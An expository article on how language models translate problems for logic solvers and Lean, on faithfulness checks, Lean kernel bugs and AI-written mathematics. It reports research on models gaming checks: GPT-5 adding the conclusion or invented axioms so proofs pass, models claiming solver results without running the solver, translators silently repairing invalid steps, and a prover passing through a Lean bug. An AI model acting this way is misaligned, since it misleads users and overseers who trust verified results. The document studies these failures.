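Both faulty translations lead to valid proofs. If Kim is a nurse on the ward, or if everyone on the ward is vaccinated, then Kim is vaccinated. But neither premise is in the problem, and the solver cannot detect this.

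LINC and Logic-LM each have a partial safeguard against bad translations. LINC generates ten translations, discards those that Prover9 can't read and takes a majority vote among the verdicts on the rest. The vote removes occasional slips, but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Logic-LM passes the solver's error messages back to the model, which revises its formulas. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, these revisions increased the share of GPT-4's translations that the solver could execute, from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among the executable translations fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%.

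A well-formed formula that misstates the problem produces no error message. In one example from Pan and colleagues, GPT-4 translated "below" as "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve.

### When a solver helps

Olausson and colleagues tested whether translation helps without a solver by having the model write the formulas and then work out the answer itself. This did no better than answering directly, so translation alone didn't help. When Prover9 did the deduction, GPT-4 reached 98.3% accuracy on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems. Its accuracy stayed close to that level as the proofs grew longer, whereas it fell on longer proofs with every other method.

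On FOLIO, whose problems are worded more naturally, the solver did not improve accuracy. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two methods failed on different problems, though. When LINC answered true or false, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But of the problems whose correct answer was true or false, LINC got only 60% right, while chain of thought got 75%.

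LINC missed so many because its translations lost information. One problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. Prover9 could not prove that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry is a person. Another translation turned "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, so Prover9 could not prove that the man was German. Omissions like these usually turn a definite answer into "uncertain". A false premise would be more dangerous, but Olausson and colleagues rarely found one in GPT-4's translations.

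He and Wang (2025) conclude in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* that a solver helps when a problem has many possible solutions to search and leaves little for the reader to infer. Their best case is the Zebra puzzle, a larger version of the puzzle about houses and pets that Kautz gave GPT-4. With three houses and three features, such as owner, pet and colour, there are 6³ = 216 possible arrangements. With six of each, there are 720⁶, or about 10¹⁷. The clues are explicit, and each translates into a single constraint.

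GPT-4o solved 28.2% of these puzzles by chain of thought, and 71.7% when it wrote a Python program for a constraint solver. On the hard puzzles, the solver raised its success rate from 8.9% to 62.1%. Even with the solver, it solved only 12.5% of the puzzles with six houses and six features.

Chain of thought scored higher when the main difficulty was understanding the English. On ordinary school arithmetic, GPT-4o scored 94.6% with chain of thought and 87.7% with Python. On EntailmentBank, which asks for conclusions from everyday statements about science, it scored 81.8% with chain of thought and 27.4% when it translated the statements into Prolog, a logic programming language. The EntailmentBank comparison puts the solver at a disadvantage because the prompt contained no worked example, and on the Zebra puzzles a single example doubled the score with Prolog.

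GPT-4o is a 2024 model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers. Newer models can do much more of the search on their own, so a solver is probably worth using only on larger puzzles now.

### Premises that the problem never stated

The English doesn't state that "Harry is a person" or that "Kim is a nurse", and adding either premise turns an uncertain verdict into a proof. Any reader would accept the premise about Harry, but the one about Kim is a guess. A model that has to produce a proof could add both kinds of premise. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models do so.

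Their models wrote proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language used in the 2024 olympiad system. Lean accepts any axiom, a statement assumed without proof, and checks only what follows. Kim and colleagues use the term "formalization gaming" for an unfaithful translation that makes a proof succeed where a faithful one would have failed. The definition doesn't require intent.

They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, on 303 problems. Of these, 203 came from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, another collection of multi-step problems. In the single-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together, and could revise them in response to Lean's error messages. In some runs, it chose its own answer. In others, the prompt told it to prove the conclusion true, or to prove it false, and to report failure if it couldn't. Some of these prompts added a hint that a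 literal translation might not be enough.

Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the single-pass outputs, depending on the model and the condition. An accepted output doesn't necessarily contain a proof, because a model that answered "uncertain" could submit a file containing only axioms, which Lean also accepts. The answers are better evidence of how well the models did. When the models chose freely, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct. When the prompt told them to prove something that didn't follow, they mostly reported failure.

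In the paired runs, a model sometimes proved a conclusion in one run and its opposite in the other. A model that does this has normally used two different translations, at least one of which must be wrong. This happened on 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the prompt. The premises of most of those problems were already contradictory in the original, and after Kim and colleagues removed these faulty problems, between 0 and 4 remained. They found no systematic gaming in the single-pass version.

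The hint may have had some effect. Kim and colleagues used another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers. It labeled as unfaithful 17 of the 49 translations from prompts with the hint and 12 of the 75 from prompts without it. These numbers are small, and because the search concentrated on wrong answers, it could easily have missed unfaithful translations that led to right answers.

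Dividing the work between two calls might seem safer. In the two-stage version, the first call wrote the axioms and the theorem and left a placeholder for the proof. The second call received this file along with the English, and its instructions were to fill in the proof without changing anything else. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues set aside two from faulty problems and sorted the other 105:

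| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented statement | 13 |
| A statement that contradicts the other axioms | 12 |
| Something else, or a faithful addition | 4 |

In the nurse problem, the most common type would be an axiom stating that Kim is vaccinated, followed by a one-line proof that cites it. A contradiction would also prove that Kim is vaccinated, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

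GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly as a last resort. Of the 88 problems where it added one, 73 also had runs in which it didn't. On those 73, the runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others. The experiment may have encouraged the additions, because if nothing followed from the first call's translation, the second call could not send it back for correction. The additions are easy to catch, since a simple program can compare the two files and list every new axiom.

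DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs. Its mistakes came in the first call, so comparing the files can't reveal them. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A strict proof needs an extra rule connecting a place with the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, identical to the conclusion. This made the proof trivial, as the model had noted in its written reasoning. The answer, "true", matched the answer key, and the language model that judged the translations did not catch the error.

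GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully, found that it couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom.

### Which assumptions are fair

Kim and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1's translation of the medals problem as unfaithful because it puts an inference into the premise, where nobody can examine it. The inference itself is understandable, since most people who hear that a country won the most medals in Tokyo will think of the Olympics. Whether a translator should be allowed to make such an inference at all is a separate question, with practical consequences in law.

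Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Know Your Limits*, using clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or is neutral. An existing dataset, ContractNLI, had labels based on how people read contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, using the same two tests as in the nurse problem. They moved 89 from entailment or contradiction to neutral and 18 in the other direction.

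One clause limits the use of confidential information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer would probably conclude that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. In strict logic, this conclusion requires the assumption that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which isn't in the clause. A solver will return "neutral" unless the translation includes that assumption.

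When five models read the contract text directly, prompted with the annotators' guidelines, they marked 12% to 30% of all examples as entailed when the correct label was neutral. When the models translated the text for Z3, which then determined the label, this error fell to between 1% and 13%. But Z3 labeled examples neutral when the clause did entail the statement in 15% to 27% of all examples for four of the models, and in about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

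The labels follow strict logic, so a solver given faithful formulas should get nearly all of them right. With the models' formulas, Z3's accuracy was only 42% to 75%. Some of the errors came from code that still wouldn't run after three rounds of repair, which happened with 29% of the examples for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model. The rest came mainly from translations that left out necessary assumptions or added unwarranted ones. Given a clause about returning materials on request, one model added axioms about permissions and about obligations that survive the end of the agreement. The models were prompted to write down assumptions from the legal context, which encouraged such additions.

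People also find it hard to tell entailed statements from neutral ones. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about this distinction. Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change a neutral verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the ward example, the system would return the question "Is Kim a nurse?" instead of "uncertain". They haven't tested the idea.

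### From the verdict to the answer

A correct verdict can still be misreported to the user, partly because solver output can be confusing, and this risk is easy to overlook. In the test of whether Kim must be vaccinated, "unsatisfiable" means yes, because it rules out Kim being unvaccinated. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, separate formalizing, deciding and narrating, and point out that a solver's certificate covers its verdict but not the sentence the user reads.

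In the contract study, Wang and colleagues ran Z3 on the formulas and also prompted each model to classify them by running the solver. The models often gave a plausible classification without executing anything, much as some agents in Gurram's tests reported results from tools that had never run. The share of cases in which a model reported entailment or contradiction but Z3 returned "neutral" ranged from 15.3% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding formulas that wouldn't run lowers Qwen's figure to 28.6%.

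The models' own classifications were more accurate than Z3's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 83.0% when it judged the formulas itself and 74.5% when Z3 checked them, even though all of the model's code eventually ran. The model could make up for gaps in its translation, whereas Z3 could use only the formulas. Someone who relied on the model's answers would therefore be right more often, but would wrongly believe that a solver had confirmed them.

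A model's answer can also depart from its own reasoning. In another problem that Kim and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. It concluded in its written reasoning that the answer was uncertain, but then answered "true". The correct answer was "false". On the medals problem, GPT-5 departed from its proof with good reason. It had proved the conclusion from an axiom that it had added itself, but it acknowledged that the axiom was illegitimate and answered "uncertain".

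For simple verdicts, developers can avoid the problem by leaving the model out of the last step. Logic-LM used fixed rules where it could to convert a verdict into one of the listed answers, and a language model for harder conversions, such as turning an assignment of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to three vehicles into the statement that the convertible is the oldest. A fixed rule can't contradict the verdict, though the verdict may still be wrong if the translation was bad.

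### Translating back and forth

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adapts a method from machine translation to test a translation when there is no correct formula to compare it against. A model translates a sentence into a formula. A separate call, which receives only the formula, translates it back into English. A third call translates that English into a second formula. Z3 then checks whether any situation makes one formula true and the other false. If none does, the two formulas are equivalent.

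They tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. All the translations had to use a fixed vocabulary of predicates, because Z3 treats predicates with different names as unrelated even when they mean the same thing. On the first pass, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law.

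When they differed, a language model looked for the step where the meaning had changed, and the system repaired that step and redid the later ones, for up to three rounds. The share of equivalent pairs rose to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step. It picked the first translation in 83% of rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, largely because it was prompted to examine that step first. When Claude looked for the faulty step and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the share rose to 91% on the traffic rules and 95% on the wildlife rules. The rules that the system failed to repair tended to have exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on something else.

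Two formulas can agree and both be wrong, so Amrollahi and colleagues also used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, the model flagged the pair as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas had failed the equivalence test as when they had passed. Claude's results on the traffic rules show little sign that repair made formulas agree at the expense of their meaning. The number of rules that passed rose from 67 to 128, while the share of passing rules with a flag rose only from 7.5% to 9.4%.

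One of the researchers then judged 25 of Claude's first translations without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The others had only minor errors. The first formula is therefore often faithful even when the test fails, because the meaning can also change when the formula is translated back into English or in the second translation. Passing seems to be a good sign, but 14 rules are too few to show how reliable it is.

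The method misses any error in the first formula that carries through the back-translation into the second formula. Suppose the first translation of the nurse problem leaves the word "nurse" out of the rule. The back-translation, made from that formula alone, reads "Everyone who works on the ward is vaccinated." The third call translates this correctly, so the two formulas match and the mistake goes undetected. An added premise that Kim is a nurse would also go undetected. But the back-translation is in plain English, so a person who can't read logic can still compare it with the original and notice that the rule now covers everyone who works on the ward instead of only the nurses.

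## AI-written mathematics checked in Lean

Bad translations should be less of a problem in mathematics than in contracts, because mathematicians already state their theorems precisely. People also need automatic checks most in mathematics, since AI systems now write proofs faster than anyone can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by its models, about 45% of them with Lean code. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that the models spent an average of three hours on each result.

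Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, too many for anyone to read, so confidence in it depends on the checker and on the much shorter statement of the theorem.

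### How Lean checks a proof

In programming, a type is a kind of value. For example, the number 7 is a term of the type "whole number". Lean treats a statement, such as 1 + 1 = 2, as a type, and a proof of that statement as a term of that type. The statement 1 + 1 = 3 is also a type, but it has no terms because it has no proof.

LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with the theorem `one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`. The name comes first, the statement follows the colon, and the proof follows the `:=`. `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation when both sides evaluate to the same value. Lean computes 1 + 1, gets 2, and accepts the proof.

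A slightly richer theorem takes two lines:

```
theorem first_part (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → P :=
  fun h => h.left
```

`Prop` is the type of statements, and `∧` means "and". The first line states that for any statements P and Q, if both hold, then P holds. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this rule to illustrate symbolic reasoning. The second line proves it with a function, because in Lean a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Here `h` is a proof of "P and Q", which is a pair, and `h.left` is its first half, a proof of P. If the second line had `h.right` instead, Lean would reject it because the function would return a proof of Q, which has the wrong type.

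Lean's kernel makes this final judgment. It is a fairly small program that checks whether a term has the type it should have. Authors rarely write long terms themselves and instead use commands called tactics, which search for a term and assemble it. Because the kernel checks only the finished term, the check is not affected if a tactic is badly programmed or a language model chooses tactics by guesswork. An author can leave a gap with the word `sorry`, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* does when it introduces the theorem that 2 = 2. Lean then accepts the statement temporarily and warns that the proof is missing.

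Someone who hears that Lean has checked a theorem still has to trust several things:

- The formal statement has to match the theorem in the paper. The kernel never receives the paper.
- The definitions behind the statement have to be right. If a file defines "prime number" wrongly, a theorem about primes is about something else.
- The axioms have to be acceptable. Most Lean mathematics uses three standard ones, but a file can add others, as GPT-5 did in the everyday logic problems.
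- The kernel has to be free of bugs that would let a bad proof through.
- If a proof uses compiled code, the compiler has to be right as well. Lean can settle some statements by compiling a program and running it, which is faster than computing inside the kernel, and it records the result as an extra axiom.

Mathlib, Lean's main library, reduces the second burden. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in it, from more than 700 contributors. A statement that uses only mathlib's definitions relies on work that many experts have already examined.

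### Four questions for OpenAI's code

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially code written by AI. Its main example is OpenAI's release.

The first question is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The post gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that for all whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. This mistake is fairly harmless, because any attempt to prove the statement will fail. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is worse, because the proof then succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

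In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code have code that neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, without restrictions on dimension, residue field or characteristic. Multiplicity is a whole number that measures how badly a geometric object behaves at a point, and the conjecture predicts that it cannot go down in a certain kind of extension. The main theorem in the Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena Project considers the corollary impressive in itself, but the Lean file does not settle the conjecture.

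OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. The blog's guess is that the company published before some formalizations were finished. The 38 cases, about 13% of the total, are only those where the main theorem is missing altogether. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven experienced Lean users report that many of the release's informal and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways."

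Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions that mathlib doesn't yet have. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. They include the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, which the blog's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked.

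According to the post, the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against some mistakes. If one of the exceptional groups were defined incorrectly, the list would probably be incomplete, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the proof isn't evidence against mistakes that weaken the theorem. If the definition of "simple group" accidentally left some groups out, the theorem would be easier to prove.

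The second question is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling a Lean file can run programs that could in theory delete his files.

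The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. A file can contain the right statement but leave a `sorry` in its proof, add a convenient axiom, or redefine a symbol so that a familiar formula no longer has its usual meaning. Comparator, a tool described in De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, guards against such problems by checking a solution file against a challenge file. The challenge file contains the statements with gaps where the proofs should be, and the solution file fills those gaps. A person therefore has to inspect only the challenge file, which is usually much shorter. Comparator also limits which axioms the solution may use.

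The fourth question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. The usual test is to run the proof through other kernels. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet checked all four questions when the post appeared in November, although its author had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

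### One sphere and six papers

On December 4, 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central open problem in topology. OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof. The Lean statement matches the main result, but the papers contain much more than that result.

A four-dimensional sphere is the counterpart, in five-dimensional space, of the surface of a ball. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map takes one onto the other and has a continuous inverse. They are smoothly equivalent if the map and its inverse are also smooth. A map can meet the first condition but not the second. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) gives the example of y = x³, which is smooth but whose inverse, the cube root, isn't smooth at zero because it has a vertical tangent there. The two lines it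 maps between are still smoothly equivalent, because the map y = x and its inverse are both smooth.

The conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere, and proving that a space is one requires ruling out every possible smooth equivalence with the standard sphere. The Lean theorem is the negation of the conjecture, so its proof establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists.

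| Claim in the papers | Does the Lean proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| At least one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists | Yes |
| Infinitely many exist | No |
| The exact value of the Yamabe invariant, a geometric quantity | No |
| The lead paper's argument, which uses Khovanov homology | No |

To show that two spaces differ, mathematicians often look for an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two equivalent spaces. The lead paper uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof uses a count of objects called monopoles (last row). So Lean has confirmed that the conjecture is false, but it has not checked the lead paper's argument. Specialists began examining the papers in early December.

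A similar mismatch caused a dispute over OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that some solutions of these equations, with an external force, blow up in finite time, and released both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the two proofs do not correspond. They distinguish between finding some Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem and translating a written proof into Lean step by step. A model that is rewarded whenever the file compiles can change an argument that doesn't work into one that does, in which case the compiled file is no evidence for the written proof.

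Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that OpenAI's solution is correct, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. A theorem can have a valid Lean proof even if nobody has verified the argument in the accompanying paper. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the method.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so none can resolve the ambiguities in every possible text. A competent reader may still be able to settle whether a particular Lean statement matches a particular theorem.

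Even when everything matches, a reader who relies on Lean takes someone else's word for the result. In the Proofs and Prompts post, mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority." By his standard, he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

### How a statement changes in translation

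Whole-number division is a common cause of misstated theorems in Lean. Suppose a paper proves that every network of a certain kind with n points has at least n^(3/2) links, and a translator writes the exponent as 3/2. Lean treats an exponent like this as a whole number unless the file specifies otherwise, and its whole-number division rounds down. So 3/2 becomes 1, and the bound becomes n instead of n^(3/2).

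For a network of 100 points, the paper guarantees at least 1,000 links, but the Lean theorem guarantees only 100. A valid proof of the Lean theorem could therefore leave most of the paper's result unproved. If the paper had instead proved that there are *at most* n^(3/2) links, the same mistake would have made the Lean theorem much stronger than the original and probably false. The prover would then have failed to find a proof, and someone might have found the error. Marking the 3 as a real number fixes the mistake, because 3/2 then keeps its ordinary value of 1.5.

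Other conventions in Lean cause similar trouble, because its functions have to return a value for every input. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing by zero or taking the real square root of −1 also gives 0. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such problems in five collections of Lean exercises used to compare AI provers. The collections held about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collections. Automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases Lean confirmed the defect, for example with a counterexample or a proof that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other.

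These figures show that published, widely used statements contain mistakes, but they are not error rates, since many of the versions overlap and a warning can be a false alarm. One exercise assumed that N was the smallest number with some property, but the assumption as written also required zero to lack that property, which zero always has. No N could satisfy the assumption, so any conclusion followed. Defects of this kind raise a prover's score. Other defects make a statement false and therefore impossible to prove, which lowers the score.

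AI translators can introduce the same kind of contradiction without anyone noticing. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested how eight translation systems handle incorrect mathematics. They took 12,784 correct steps from written solutions, had a language model slightly change each one in a way that should make it invalid, and gave both versions to the systems. A faithful translation of an invalid step should be false. A separate AI prover tried to prove or refute each translation in Lean.

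In one example, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and reached the value 45, which the altered version changed to 51. A system called Kimina translated x as a real number in the correct step but as a whole number in the altered one. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the altered step's assumption was impossible, and its false conclusion could be proved from it.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four systems specially trained in translation did it often, probably because their training rewarded them for producing statements that Lean could prove. On the harder problems, Goedel, the best of the four on correct steps, generally did it most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. The result matters most for proposals to check a model's chain of thought by translating each step into Lean, because a translator that repairs mistakes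 would hide the ones the check is meant to find.

The best current models make few translation errors on textbook material. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate 227 university-level statements. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models judged that it kept the meaning. Their own system, which could use tools such as the Lean compiler, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but faithful ones for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong, which accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures. Compiler feedback helped most in getting translations to compile, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled were judged to have changed the meaning.

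The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better. As the judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review of the 54 rejections found only 4 real translation errors, so the judge was making more mistakes than the translators. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it helped assess its own work. Research papers also use less familiar definitions than university courses do, so these rates may not hold for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

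A more mechanical test checks whether the translation has the same consequences as the original statement. In the network example, "at least n^(3/2) links" implies that a network of 100 points has at least 500 links. "At least n links" doesn't imply that, so if Lean can't derive this consequence from the translation, the translation is probably wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automates this test. A language model writes some statements that should follow from the original and some that shouldn't, and Lean tests whether they follow from the translation.

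On a set of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. Checking whether the statement was well formed caught 41.2%, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. The method targets the same known types of error that the set contains, such as a missing assumption, so it may do less well on unexpected mistakes.

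### Bugs in Lean itself

In the summer of 2026, people began using AI to look for bugs in proof checkers, and they found several in Lean. The worst kind of bug lets the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that by definition has no proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, such a bug would let someone prove any statement.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in July, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that could be used to fake a proof in Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release note for the fix, explains that only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug. Such a program already had cruder ways to fake a proof, so the bug added little risk. It did not affect comparator.

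A more serious case followed on July 25, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, but Lean accepted it only because of a bug. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of False and reported the problem. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour later, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) is also dated July 28.

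De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, classifies the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The kernel was missing a check in its handling of one complicated kind of type definition. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean rejects the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. A mathematician would therefore not have run into the bug by accident. But someone who wants to submit a fake proof can bypass the earlier stage, so de Moura argues that the kernel can't rely on it.

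The third fault was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. A basic function for handling text gave one result according to its logical definition and another when Lean compiled and ran it. A proof that used both results could reach a contradiction, and the company used such a contradiction to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that received Lean's blue check marks. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety problem about 90 minutes after the report, and it was in place after about three hours. The remaining mismatch took five days to fix.

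### Other kernels and lists of axioms

The standard defence against a kernel bug is to check proofs with a second kernel written by different programmers, which is unlikely to have the same mistake. This defence failed in the Collatz case, where Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof after a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted it. He argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel and store bulky proofs for rechecking to little benefit, although he acknowledges that Isabelle, which has a different design, has had soundness bugs too.

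De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days after Paulson's post, explains that nanoda did have the check that Lean's kernel lacked. Kumar's proof got past nanoda through an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean, but the copy that accepted the proof was out of date. OpenAI then helped the Lean team search for more mistakes in the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all the ones they found. This answers part of Paulson's objection, though people found those bugs by searching for them, not because nanoda had rejected a proof that Lean accepted. The case also showed that a second kernel has to be independent of the first. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its programmer had carried over that part of Lean's design.

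The Lean team has since made rechecking much easier. In October, De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a single command could run a proof through the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds.

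That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. Con-leche could also go wrong if the compiler that turns it into a working program has a bug. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and verified that the translation follows the same procedure. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge published in November.

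Checking a proof with additional kernels doesn't catch errors in compiled code, because the compiled result enters the proof as an axiom, and kernels accept axioms without proof. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the list contains the three standard axioms and a fourth that records the use of compiled code, so a reader who knows what to look for would see the problem. Exploiting a kernel bug requires no extra axiom, so the list wouldn't have exposed the fake disproof of Collatz, and a careful reader needs both the list and the additional kernels.

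AI systems might start to look for such bugs when a real proof is too difficult. Breitner considered this a theoretical worry in December 2026, because he had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three earlier proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, that appeared to succeed only because of a bug in one of Lean's search commands. This could happen without the model intending it, because training that rewards any proof the checker accepts also rewards proofs accepted because of a bug.

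A small test of all four Xena Project questions suggests that most of the remaining problems are mismatches between the descriptions of results and their Lean statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the questions to 26 Lean files behind a website written by AI. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems listed an axiom that the site's stated policy excluded, because an update had changed how Lean filled in one routine step. After repairs, all 26 files passed six kernel checks. But AI agents comparing the site's descriptions with the Lean statements found thirteen descriptions that claimed more than the files proved, and left another twenty possible mismatches for later review.

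## Addition inside a language model

Calculators, logic solvers and Lean apply rules written by people. But when a language model adds 36 and 59 without a tool, researchers have to infer from its activations how it gets 95. Addition is a good place to look for internal symbols because the symbolic method is familiar from school: add the ones, carry if necessary, then add the tens. A network that used this method would need a variable for each digit and another for the carry.

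### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, computes this sum. They studied its features, patterns of activation that respond to a recognizable property of the text, such as a number ending in 9. They recorded how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and estimated which features influenced which others.

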